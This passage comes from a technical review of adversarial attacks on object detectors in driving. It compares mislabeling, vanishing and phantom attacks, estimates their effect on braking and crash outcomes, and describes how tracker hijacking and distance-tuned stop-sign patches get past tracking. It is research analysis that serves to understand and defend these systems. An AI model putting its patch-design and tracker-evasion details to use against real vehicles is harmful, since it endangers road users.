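| ODI | 98.8% | 5.4% | 40.2% | 21.9% |
| Everywhere | 99.8% | 23.0% | 72.7% | 54.0% |
| L2T | 100.0% | 41.5% | 93.6% | 77.6% |

SU, ODI, Everywhere and L2T all transform the image before computing the gradient. SU also attacks a random crop of the image and pushes the crop's features toward those of the whole image. ODI renders the image on the surface of a random 3D object under varying light. Everywhere attacks many small regions at once so that the target label doesn't depend on the one part of the image the surrogate attends to. L2T was designed for attacks that succeed with any wrong label, yet it beat Everywhere on all seven unseen models.

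Larger image changes can't explain the improvement over 2016. A budget of 16 keeps the root-mean-square change at or below 16, while Liu and colleagues got 1.6% from single surrogates with changes of about 23. Success on the surrogate is also a poor guide to success on other models. SU and L2T both reached 100% on ResNet-50, but L2T succeeded about 14 times as often on unseen models because SU had overfitted to its surrogate, much as a patch can.

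Forcing a chosen label is still harder than causing an arbitrary error. DRA, an attack that fine-tunes the surrogate and counts any wrong label as a success, averaged an 88% success rate on the same seven models with only ten steps. Defenses also stop chosen-label attacks more easily. Everywhere and L2T succeeded less than 3% of the time against four of the five defenses in the benchmark. An attack called OPS reportedly reached 36% to 70% against all five, but Wang and colleagues write that every attack had limited effect on the defenses, so those figures may be a mistake.

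Targeted attacks transfer much less well between detectors than between classifiers. On Pascal VOC at a budget of 30, the full context attack averaged 51% success on unseen detectors, with up to six tries and only 19 wrong labels to choose from. L2T did better against classifiers with one try, about half the budget and 999 wrong labels. The gap may be due to the detectors, but it may also be due to the attacks, because the TOG procedure behind the context attack doesn't use random transformations. OSFD does, and it became much less effective on unseen detectors without them.

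Running L2T against detectors with a chosen label would help settle this. Whenever a transformation rotated or resized the image, the attacker would have to rotate or resize the desired boxes to match.

### Causes specific to detectors

A clean relabeling is harder because the attack must relabel every strong candidate box on an object. This can't explain the low success rates in the context studies, though, because they counted an attack as successful even if the old label remained.

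DETR also fits this explanation poorly. Its training discourages duplicate boxes, so an attacker should often have only one prediction to relabel, but DETR was among the hardest detectors to fool with a chosen label.

Detectors also differ in how they turn features into labels. In SSD, background competes with the object classes for probability, while YOLOv3 scores objectness separately. A change that pushes an object partway toward "bus" might therefore cause one detector to label it a bus and another to miss it.

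This is plausible but conjecture. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit showed that damage can carry over almost fully between detectors with the same backbone, but they didn't track what happened to individual labels.

The rest of the scene might also make a detector more likely to return the correct label. In *Out-of-the-box*, Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) measured how much detectors rely on pixels outside an object's box. For each detection, they looked for a minimal set of pixels that was enough to produce it with everything else masked. About 62% of these sets extended beyond the box on YOLOv11 and 63% on RT-DETR, a fast relative of DETR. In one picture of a cake, blurring some pixels outside the box removed the detection.

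Detectors use context, but the amount varies. For YOLOv11's most confident detections, an average of 94% of the pixel set was inside the box, compared with 53% for its least confident ones. Each image contained only one detected object, so the results concern backgrounds more than neighboring objects.

Neighboring objects seem to have little effect on an object's label. In the first context study, sensible helper objects beat random ones by only 3.8 percentage points.

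### Relabeling without transfer

Part of the difficulty is already present on the surrogate detectors used to build the attack. On Pascal VOC at a budget of 10, the full context attack had an average success rate of 66% on its two surrogates and 29% on unseen detectors. Its 34% failure rate on the surrogates is nearly half of its 71% failure rate on unseen detectors.

*On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* compares three attack goals when the attacker has full access to the detector. Its attacks are unusual because they change the pixels of one object to make the detector fail on another object that doesn't overlap it. The experiment used the same COCO images and the same pairs of objects for every goal, with 4,000 images per detector. The mislabeling attack aimed for a random class.

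The table gives the odds of success (successes divided by failures) after 200 steps, relative to the vanishing attack. A value of 0.5 means the odds of success are half those of the vanishing attack.

| Detector | Mislabeling | Random-output |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| SSD | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| RetinaNet | 0.27 | 1.11 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.32 | 2.20 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 0.49 | 0.96 |

Mislabeling was harder than vanishing on every detector. Random-output attacks did better than vanishing attacks on Faster R-CNN but didn't differ significantly from them on RetinaNet and Cascade R-CNN, so having a specific goal doesn't consistently make an attack more or less successful.

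SSD and RetinaNet provide the cleanest comparison because vanishing and mislabeling both attack the class loss on these detectors, while on the other three they attack different parts of the training loss. The only difference on SSD and RetinaNet is whether the desired class is background or a random object class. Choosing an object class still cut the odds of success by 42% on SSD and 73% on RetinaNet. The paper had predicted this because background includes everything COCO doesn't label and so covers much of the space of possible images. This matches the explanation for classifiers, where the region for any one label can be very small.

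The true gap may be wider, because the paper's success rate for mislabeling seems to include objects that didn't get the chosen label. In one of its examples of a successful mislabeling attack, a person disappears instead.

If the size of the target area explains the difficulty, labels to which the detector already assigns a higher probability should be easier to produce. The evidence is mixed. A higher initial probability for the chosen class helped the attack on RetinaNet and had no clear effect on SSD, Faster R-CNN or Cascade R-CNN. On YOLOv3, the fitted model implies that it helped only for objects detected with confidence above about 0.56. In the TOG results, the most-likely class was clearly easier to produce than the least-likely one.

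### Removing and relabeling by trial and error

An attacker without a surrogate can run the target detector on many slightly altered versions of an image and keep the changes that help. Navaratnarajah and colleagues developed such an attack, BlackCAtt (Black-box Causal Attacks), which concentrates on the pixels that a detection depends on. They compared it with existing query-based attacks such as Square Attack and PRFA. The following success rates are for YOLOv11n, the smallest YOLOv11 model, on images with several detected objects. Image changes were limited to 4/255, or roughly 4 brightness levels on average.

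| Attack | Remove a detection | Change a label | Add a detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 4.4% | 0.6% | 17.3% |
| PRFA | 2.5% | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| BlackCAtt | 4.4% | 0.2% | 15.3% |

With two further variants included, removal succeeded 1.9% to 4.4% of the time and relabeling 0% to 0.6%. Any new label appears to count as a successful relabeling, which makes the low rates more striking, but they are based on very few images. The text gives a sample of 200, but one success in 200 would be 0.5%, and the table includes a rate of 0.1%.

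The gap between removal and relabeling persists in other settings, though its size varies:

- When the attacks could change at most 0.5% of the pixels, but by larger amounts, removal succeeded 13% to 16% of the time and relabeling 1.1% to 2.0%.
- On images with one detected object, removal succeeded 11% to 28% of the time and relabeling 0.2% to 5.4%.
- In a simpler version of the attack, which added noise to the important pixels under a limit of 10/255, removal succeeded 25% to 33% of the time and relabeling 15% to 23%.

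The last result suggests that the search method is partly responsible. Relabeling also nearly always failed on RT-DETR, and Navaratnarajah and colleagues suspect that their loss function didn't guide the search toward a new label.

Tests they ran before building the full attack support that suspicion. They blurred, shifted or brightened the important pixels, or added noise to them, either inside or outside the box, without aiming for a particular outcome or searching for the most effective change. The table totals the outcomes over all eight combinations of change and location, so one image can count more than once.

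| Detector | Detections removed | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | 4,198 | 2,134 |
| Faster R-CNN | 64 | 114 |
| RT-DETR | 97 | 483 |

On YOLOv11, untargeted perturbations removed a detection about twice as often as they changed its label. On RT-DETR, they changed the label five times as often as they removed the detection. So relabeling isn't always harder than removal, at least when any new label will do. These preliminary tests didn't hold both outcomes to the same perturbation budget, but they still suggest that the YOLOv11n rates may not generalize to other detectors.

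### Telling the explanations apart

The best-supported explanation is that any one label is a small target. It fits the classifier experiments, the comparison between background and object classes on SSD and RetinaNet, and TOG's poor results with least-likely labels. Overfitting to the surrogate also has strong support, but only from classifiers, where random transformations raised success from a few percent to more than three quarters. Context has a measurable but apparently small effect. Differences in class scoring remain untested, and the number of candidate boxes can't explain the rates in the context studies.

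An experiment could separate these causes by varying one factor at a time and recording, for every object, whether the detector kept the box, whether it dropped the original label, and which label it assigned.

| Possible cause | What to vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Small target area | The desired class: background, most-likely, random or least-likely | Success falls in that order, even on the surrogate |
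| Overfitting to the surrogate | Random image transformations during the attack | Success rises much more on unseen detectors than on the surrogate |
| Different class scoring | The layers after the backbone, with the backbone unchanged | The old label loses just as often, but the chosen one wins less often |
| Several candidate boxes | The number of strong candidates on the object | The old and new labels appear together more often as the number grows |
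| Pull from the scene | Neighboring objects and background, present or painted over | The chosen label wins more often when they are gone |

For the class-scoring test, researchers would have to train several detectors with the same frozen backbone and the same images, because downloaded models differ in too many ways at once.

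## Which failure does most harm to a driving planner

A driving planner is software that turns a list of detected objects into speed and steering. It predicts where each object will go and picks a path that avoids them all. Missed objects, phantom objects and wrong labels disrupt this process in different ways, and any of the three could arguably be the most dangerous.

### Missed objects and stopping distance

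A planner can't avoid an object that isn't on its list. If the detector finds the object later, the car may no longer have room to stop.

Suppose a car is traveling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), needs 0.5 seconds to respond to a new detection and then brakes at 6 m/s². It covers 7.5 meters before the brakes act and another 18.75 meters while braking, so it needs about 26 meters to stop. If an obstacle standing in the lane first appears in the detections at 20 meters, only 12.5 meters remain for braking, and the car hits it at

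$$v = \sqrt{15^2 - 2 \times 6 \times 12.5} \approx 8.7 \text{ m/s}$$

The same calculation gives the outcome for other distances.

| Obstacle first detected at | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 40 m | Stops with 13.8 m to spare |
| 30 m | Stops with 3.8 m to spare |
| 20 m | Hits at 8.7 m/s |
| 15 m | Hits at 11.6 m/s |
| 10 m | Hits at 14.0 m/s |
| 7.5 m or less | Hits at 15 m/s |

The harm depends on when the miss happens as well as how long it lasts. An attack that hides the obstacle for two seconds, while the car is between 60 and 30 meters away, changes nothing. An attack that hides it for 0.4 seconds, starting at 26 meters, turns a safe stop into a crash at about 8.5 m/s.

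*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) found a similar sensitivity in simulated cars that use lidar, a laser range sensor. When the car ahead disappeared from the detections for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The controller treated the reappearing car as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. Collisions were rarer in stop-and-go traffic, but the gap to the car ahead fell below one meter in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% normally. Of the error types studied, missed objects reduced safety the most.

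### Phantom objects and the cars behind

Braking for nothing seems much safer than driving into someone, and *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes failing to react to real hazards as more critical than phantom braking. But phantom braking is also dangerous, mainly to the cars behind.

Suppose the same car brakes at 6 m/s² for a phantom while another car follows 15 meters behind at the same speed. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard, the second car hits the first at a relative speed of 9 m/s, slightly faster than the crash into the obstacle detected at 20 meters. If the gap were more than 22.5 meters, the cars wouldn't touch. A phantom therefore causes a crash only when another car is following closely, and the people in both cars have seat belts and airbags, unlike a pedestrian the detector misses.

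Official records give some idea of how often needless braking leads to crashes, though they concern ordinary malfunctions rather than attacks. In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars that reportedly slowed for no reason with adaptive cruise control on. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), a typical complaint described a loss of 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed. The agency received 1,182 complaints but identified no collisions, and closed the investigation in June 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard. It added that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

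Honda's record is worse. When NHTSA upgraded an investigation of the CR-V and Accord in April 2024, it had 1,294 complaints of automatic emergency brakes activating without cause. After combining reports from all sources, it counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related. The agency also upgraded a second investigation, of about 295,000 Honda Insight and Passport vehicles (*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2025). In July 2026, Honda announced new software for some older CR-Vs and Accords. Blank's *Product Update* (2026) told dealers that programming issues could cause unexpected deceleration.

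The Tesla complaints were about cruise control and the Honda complaints were about emergency braking, which may explain why their crash records differ. Tesla drivers also typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and their cars didn't come to a complete stop. A driverless car has nobody to press the accelerator, so a phantom object that stays in view could keep it stopped in traffic.

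Drivers outside the United States have also reported phantom braking. In July, Topalidou (2026) reported in *Drivers in France take legal action over ‘phantom braking’* that eleven drivers in France had filed a legal complaint over it. One said that the car had suddenly stopped while travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway. The French transport ministry is investigating possible software or sensor faults.

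Regulators have started to test for false braking as well as missed hazards. FMVSS 127, a US standard for automatic emergency braking, includes two false-activation tests (4activeSystems, *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*). In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks. In the other, it passes between two vehicles outside its path. Neither test involves an adversarial pattern. NHTSA issued the standard in May 2024 with a deadline of September 2029, but Harris, Cheatum and Brown wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (April 2026) that litigation and a government freeze had left its future uncertain.

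### Wrong labels and predicted motion

A wrong label can be as dangerous as a missed object if it makes the planner expect the wrong movement. This happened in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018, when an Uber test vehicle in self-driving mode killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the system's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

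Uber's system sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other", and used the label to help predict each object's path. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an "other" object as static. Whenever an object's label changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
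|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but none of her predicted paths entered the SUV's lane until 1.5 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds, the SUV was still 74 meters away. Under the system's own limits on braking force and how quickly it could build up, the SUV needed about 42 meters to stop from its speed at that point, so a correct prediction then would have left plenty of room.

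By 1.2 seconds before impact, the system could no longer avoid the crash within those limits. It then suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in emergencies, and the SUV hit her at 39 mph. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

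The label "pedestrian" might not have been enough to save her. The system assigned no expected goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from their movement if their label stayed the same. The repeated label changes caused much of the harm because the system discarded the evidence of her sideways movement each time. Uber later changed the system to keep an object's history when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new software would have identified her and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

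Mistaking a car for a truck usually matters much less. Uber's system put both in the "vehicle" class, so the error wouldn't have reached the path prediction. Bao and colleagues found that mislabeling attacks transfer more easily when the wrong label is similar to the right one, so the errors that are easiest to cause on an unseen detector may often change the car's behavior least.

Traffic signs are an important exception, because the label determines what the car should do. Two speed-limit signs are close in meaning and appearance, but confusing 30 with 80 gives the planner the wrong limit. If a detector labels a stop sign as a sports ball, the planner loses the instruction to stop, just as if the sign had vanished. A map that includes signs, as Uber's maps of its test routes did, can limit the damage, but it can't contain a temporary sign that workers put up that morning.

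### How fear of phantoms makes misses worse

Uber added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme maneuvers. With such a pause, the car in the braking example would need about 41 meters to stop instead of 26. This would make an attacker's job much easier, because they would only have to delay a detection briefly.

The worry about needless braking was reasonable. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test vehicles had 37 other crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. The NTSB doesn't state how many followed needless braking, so we can't tell from these numbers how dangerous phantom detections were. But waiting for confirmation before braking, or raising the confidence threshold, prevents some responses to phantom objects at the risk of responding later to real ones.

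### Measuring the change in the plan

mAP ignores all of this. It gives the same penalty for missing a parked car in the distance as for missing one that brakes just ahead. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed measuring how much a detector's errors change the planned path instead.

They trained a neural network to predict where a car will go over the next four seconds from a map and the boxes of nearby objects. The network divides the surroundings into squares 0.3 meters wide and gives the probability that the car will be in each one at each future moment. To score a detector, they run the network once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, then add up the differences:

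$$\mathrm{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left( p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid o^*) \,\Vert\, p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid o) \right)$$

$o^*$ is the true set of objects, $o$ is the detected set, and $x_{t+\Delta}$ is the car's position a time $\Delta$ from now. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A perfect detector scores 0, and higher scores are worse.

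In a simplified case, the planner can only go on or stop. If it assigns "go on" a probability of 90% in the true scene and a phantom lowers that to 80%, the divergence is only 0.04. If the phantom lowers it to 10% instead, the divergence is 1.76.

Philion and colleagues found that removing five vehicles from a scene raised PKL more when the vehicles were close or moving fast, while a standard detection score hardly changed. False boxes did the most damage on the car's most likely path. When they ranked the real errors of MEGVII, a leading detector, most of the worst cases had false boxes near the car. In the worst case, a false box made the truck ahead appear to be moving backward, so the network predicted a stop.

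In scenes where PKL and the standard score differed on which errors were more dangerous, online workers agreed with PKL 79% of the time, though some of their comments suggested that they hadn't fully understood the task.

This doesn't settle whether phantoms are worse than misses, because PKL measures how much the plan changes, not the harm that follows. In the two-option example, suppose the planner assigns "go on" a probability of 10% when the detector finds a real obstacle and 90% when the detector misses it. The divergence is 1.76, the same as for the large phantom error, although the phantom causes an unnecessary stop and the miss could cause a collision.

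PKL, as Philion and colleagues built it, also can't measure mislabeling. The network receives the outlines of the boxes but not their labels, so labeling a pedestrian as a car doesn't change the score if the box stays the same.

*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) reports that PKL broadly agrees with mAP but differs from it at intersections, in dense traffic, at high speed, in rain and at night. For the MEGVII detector, PKL was 0.13 with the car standing still and 1.35 at the lowest moving speeds, while mAP was about 0.5 in both cases. PKL's planning network doesn't receive the intended route as input, so it can't determine whether the car should turn at an intersection.

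*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) instead measures how an error changes the planner's own cost, the quantity it uses to compare possible plans. In one example, faulty detections caused extremely abrupt braking. The cost-based score flagged this as serious, but PKL did not.

### Separate scores for misses and phantoms

A more recent approach avoids combining misses and phantoms in one number. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, score a missed object by the hardest braking it would require and a phantom by the total speed it would cost the car. Both start from the constant braking needed to avoid an object ahead. If the object moves at constant speed, this is

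$$a = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2\,(R - \Delta v \, t)}$$

where $\Delta v$ is the speed at which the car approaches the object, $R$ is the distance to it and $t$ is the reaction time. For the obstacle that the example car detects at 20 meters, $a$ is 9 m/s², well above the 6 m/s² that the car can manage. For a stationary phantom at 40 meters, it is about 3.5 m/s².

The score for a missed object is the highest required braking $a$ while the detector misses it. The score for a phantom is the average $a$ multiplied by how long the phantom lasts. In one recording, a phantom stayed about 20 meters ahead for 19 seconds. The required braking never exceeded 1.6 m/s², but the phantom would have slowed the car by a total of 7.2 m/s.

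Kaul and colleagues scored the errors of three detection and tracking systems on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives. They called a miss critical if it required braking of at least 4 m/s², and a phantom critical if it reduced speed by at least 2.5 m/s. The table covers cars only. Each error counts once, however long it lasts. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

| System | Misses | Critical misses | Phantoms | Critical phantoms |
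|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 3,252 | 696 (21%) | 36,239 | 4,816 (13%) |
| CenterPoint | 3,554 | 764 (21%) | 40,172 | 3,468 (9%) |
| BEVFusion | 3,865 | 919 (24%) | 3,440 | 454 (13%) |

A miss was more likely to be critical than a phantom on all three systems, but two of the systems produced so many phantoms that critical phantoms far outnumbered critical misses. The low confidence threshold of 0.1 probably contributed to this. Most errors of either kind were not critical.

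These counts overstate the danger because the method ignores lanes. About 90% of the critical missed cars were outside the test car's path, often by more than 20 meters. The two cutoffs also measure different things, so a critical phantom isn't necessarily as bad as a critical miss. The speed loss in a typical Tesla complaint, 4.5 to 8.9 m/s, is well above the phantom cutoff, yet NHTSA identified no collisions.

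The phantom score can also misrank the danger to following cars. In one scene, a phantom that required gentle braking of 1.46 m/s² for 12 seconds scored 17.5, while one that required braking of 6.4 m/s² for 1.5 seconds scored 9.5. The harder braking is more likely to surprise the driver behind.

### Injecting errors into a simulated car

The most direct way to compare failures is to insert them into a simulated car's detections and count the crashes. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) did this in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, using 18,356 simulations of an intersection without traffic lights. Five cars with the right of way crossed in front of the automated car, which had to find a safe gap between them.

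In about half of the simulations, the researchers could remove a car from the detections, add a phantom car, block part of the view, shift the cars' positions or delay the information. About 1% of the simulations without injected errors ended in a collision. The table shows how each error changed the odds of a collision compared with those runs.

| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to none |
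|---|---|
| Missed car | 5.20 |
| Blocked region of the view | 4.92 |
| Shift in direction | 2.52 |
| Phantom car | 2.23 |
| Delay of about 0.3 or 0.6 seconds | 1.81 |
| Error in distance | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

Missing a car raised the odds more than twice as much as adding one. The difference is unlikely to be chance, because the 95% confidence intervals, 3.91 to 6.88 and 1.53 to 3.17, don't overlap. Both estimates are averages over runs in which the error was rare and runs in which it was common. In half of the error settings, a single random draw at the start of each run decided whether the error would occur at all, with a chance of 1% to 50%, so a persistent missed car is probably more dangerous than the table shows.

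But the setup makes phantoms look less harmful. The scenario has no traffic behind the automated car, so nobody can rear-end it when it brakes for a phantom. A run in which the car stops and never crosses counts as collision-free, although on a real road the car would block traffic. Adding following cars and a penalty for getting stuck could narrow the gap considerably.

Nascimento and colleagues didn't inject wrong labels separately, and their simple controller relied on the positions of the other cars, so the experiment can't show how harmful mislabeling is compared with the other failures. A useful comparison would need pedestrians, cyclists and signs, and a planner that treats them differently. It would also need to test stable wrong labels separately from the changing ones that contributed to the Tempe crash.

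Of the failures tested, missing a nearby object in the car's path is the most dangerous for planners like those in these simulations. Researchers inserted the errors directly into the detections, so the results don't show how often an attack could produce them. An attack on a camera image must also affect enough consecutive frames to get past tracking and change what the vehicle does.

### When the system isn't driving

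The order of harm can differ in other uses of detectors. In surveillance, a missed intruder defeats the purpose of the system, while one phantom takes a guard a few seconds to check. But hundreds of phantoms a night could be almost as bad as a miss if the guards start ignoring alarms.

For a system that counts people or vehicles, false boxes can do more damage than missed ones. If 100 people are in view, hiding all of them lowers the count by 100, but flooding the detector's output with false boxes can add thousands. Mistaking a car for a truck doesn't change the total, but the car would be overcharged at a toll gate that charges trucks more.

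## Whether detector errors survive tracking and change what the vehicle does

Most attack papers measure success on single images, but a vehicle's software links detected boxes across many frames into tracks, which record where each object has been and how fast it is moving. The planner uses these tracks to decide when to brake or steer, so an error that lasts one frame may never reach it.

### How a track starts and ends

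For each new frame, a typical tracker predicts where every tracked object should be, usually with a Kalman filter, which combines past motion with new measurements. It then matches the predicted boxes to the detected boxes by how much they overlap. If a detection matches no existing track, the tracker starts a new track only after the detection appears in several consecutive frames, which filters out brief false alarms. When a tracked object goes undetected, the tracker keeps predicting its position and drops the track only after a longer run of misses.

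Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, use settings that earlier tracking research recommended. At 30 frames per second, a track needs 6 consecutive detections to start, and the tracker drops it after 60 consecutive misses. If an attack succeeds in each frame with probability $p$, independently of the other frames, its chance of succeeding in $n$ given frames in a row is $p^n$. The average wait for the first such run is

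$$\frac{1-p^n}{(1-p)\,p^n} \text{ frames.}$$

| Attack | Success per frame | Run needed | Chance in a given run | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase a tracked object | 95% | 60 frames | 5% | 13.8 s |
| Erase a tracked object | 98% | 60 frames | 30% | 3.9 s |
| Create a phantom | 90% | 6 frames | 53% | 0.3 s |
| Create a phantom | 50% | 6 frames | 1.6% | 4.2 s |

A phantom that appears in only half the frames gets a track about as quickly as a vanishing attack that succeeds in 98% of frames removes one. Jia and colleagues say that erasing an object takes a success rate above 98%, because even one failure in 60 frames lowers the rate to 59/60, or about 98.3%. An attack with that average rate would get through a given run of 60 frames without a failure only 36% of the time.

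Real attacks violate the independence assumption. A patch that fails at one distance or angle will probably fail in the next frame too, so failures cluster. Suppose an attack fails in 60 of 1,200 frames. If the failures are scattered, the attack may never succeed in 60 consecutive frames, but if they all come at the end, it succeeds in 1,140 consecutive frames.

The 60-frame rule also protects only objects that already have a track. A new track requires 6 consecutive detections, so to hide an object from the start, the attacker only has to interrupt each run of detections before it reaches 6. Under the same independence assumption, a patch that works in half the frames delays the first track by 4.2 seconds on average, and one that works in 80% of frames delays it by about 11 minutes.

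A tracker that pairs boxes by position alone will attach a mislabeled box to the existing track, so a mislabeling attack doesn't need to start or end a track. Its effect then depends on how the system combines labels over time. Uber's test vehicle, for example, discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed.

### Moving a track instead of erasing it

Jia and colleagues found a way around the long run of misses, which they call tracker hijacking. It combines vanishing with fabrication:

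1. Erase the real box around, say, the car ahead.
2. Create a similar box slightly to one side, close enough for the tracker to pair it with the car's track.
3. Let the tracker calculate a false sideways speed from the shift.
4. Stop the attack. The detector finds the car again, but the track has drifted too far away to match it.

The false track can then last for 60 frames, or two seconds, while the real car has no track until the detector has found it in 6 consecutive frames. An attacker could make a parked car seem to pull out, causing an emergency stop, or make the car ahead seem to leave the lane. In the second case, the real car stays untracked for about 0.2 seconds after the attack ends. In the earlier braking example, that delay at the worst moment would turn the safe stop into a crash at about 6 m/s.

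The researchers tested this on 20 driving clips, using YOLOv3 and changing a small area on the back of the target vehicle. Hijacking took two or three attacked frames on average. With three, it succeeded nearly every time, while erasure succeeded at most about 25% of the time within the 60-frame limit. Erasure could succeed early if the camera car turned while the object was missing, because the object then reappeared too far from its predicted position.

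These results come from attacks that had full access to the detector and digitally altered recorded video. An attack counted as successful if the object's box no longer matched any track, so the test didn't measure what a vehicle would do.

*ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) made hijacking work with physical patches. The method first searches for the best place on the vehicle for a patch, then trains the patch to erase the real box and create the shifted one. In digital tests with four detectors and four trackers, it succeeded 98.1% of the time on average, about four times as often as the method by Jia and colleagues. The near-perfect result that Jia and colleagues reported applies once the attacker has fooled the detector in three consecutive frames, which their method probably often fails to do.

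On a real vehicle, the new patches hijacked the track in 77.5% of tests on average, across different backgrounds and lighting. In a simulator running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, they caused a collision or an unnecessary emergency stop 81.3% of the time. The attacker needed the detector's weights but not the tracker's details. Hijacking is probably harder to transfer than erasure because it requires controlling a box's position and shape as well as its score.

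### Stop signs in a full driving system

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether published attacks could make a simulated car run a stop sign. They printed the attacked signs, filmed them from 45 meters down to 4, and measured how often a detector found them in each of nine distance bands. The simulation randomly dropped detections to match the measured rates and passed the rest to a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers.

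The tests covered five combinations of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. The car never ran the stop sign, even though the strongest attack had an average success rate of 71.2% on single frames.

That average makes the attack look much stronger than it was. It comes from using Eykholt and colleagues' stickers against YOLOv2, and the table shows how often YOLOv2 missed the sign with and without the stickers.

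| Distance | Ordinary sign missed | Attacked sign missed |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 41.8% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 10.0% |
| 10–15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% |
| 15–20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% |
| 20–25 m | 100% | 99.9% |
| 25–45 m (four bands) | 100% | 100% |
| Average of the nine bands | 66.4% | 71.2% |

YOLOv2 couldn't detect even an unaltered sign beyond 20 meters, so by the same measure, it would have counted as a successful attack 66.4% of the time.

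The attacks also failed at the distances that mattered most, just before the car had to brake. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 meters to stop. Under the attack by Zhao and colleagues, YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 meters, so the tracker did not drop it.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks, calling the new method SysAdv. Its first change concerns the size of the sign in the training images. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears $s = Lf/D$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. For a car approaching at constant speed $v$, with a camera recording $\eta$ frames per second, the number of frames per pixel of sign width is

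$$\frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{\eta L f}{v s^2}$$

where $F$ counts the frames since the approach began. The sign is therefore small for most of the approach. Earlier attacks trained equally on all sizes, while SysAdv favors small ones in proportion to $1/s^2$. Its second change is to train only on distances from the farthest point of detection down to the braking distance, since hiding the sign any later can't prevent the car from stopping in time.

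The table shows how often the car ran the sign. FTE is a sign attack from 2022.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original | New sizes only | New distances only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
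| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

The 10% result also needed an extra loss term to smooth the pattern. The average violation rate rose from 0% to about 72%. Tracking therefore stopped attacks designed without accounting for it, but not attacks designed for the whole approach. In every case, the attacker had full access to the detector.

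Whether the original attacks failed also depended on the tracker. Apollo starts a track after 4 detections and drops it after 6 misses, while Autoware, another open driving system, uses 3 and 5. With gentle braking of 3.4 m/s² at 35 mph, the original FTE attack made the car run the stop sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's settings and 50% with Autoware's. With braking of 6 m/s², the car never ran the sign with either system's settings. In the simple calculation, an attack that hides an object in 95% of frames has a 74% chance of hiding it for the six frames Apollo takes to drop a track, compared with 5% for the 60-frame limit. Much of the phantom's advantage disappears when a tracker drops objects quickly.

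Hiding pedestrians was easier. An existing adversarial T-shirt led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs, averaged over three YOLO detectors and three speeds, and SysAdv raised this to 82%. The published comparison includes no runs with an ordinary shirt, so it doesn't show how many of those collisions the pattern caused.

### Commercial cars and sign memory

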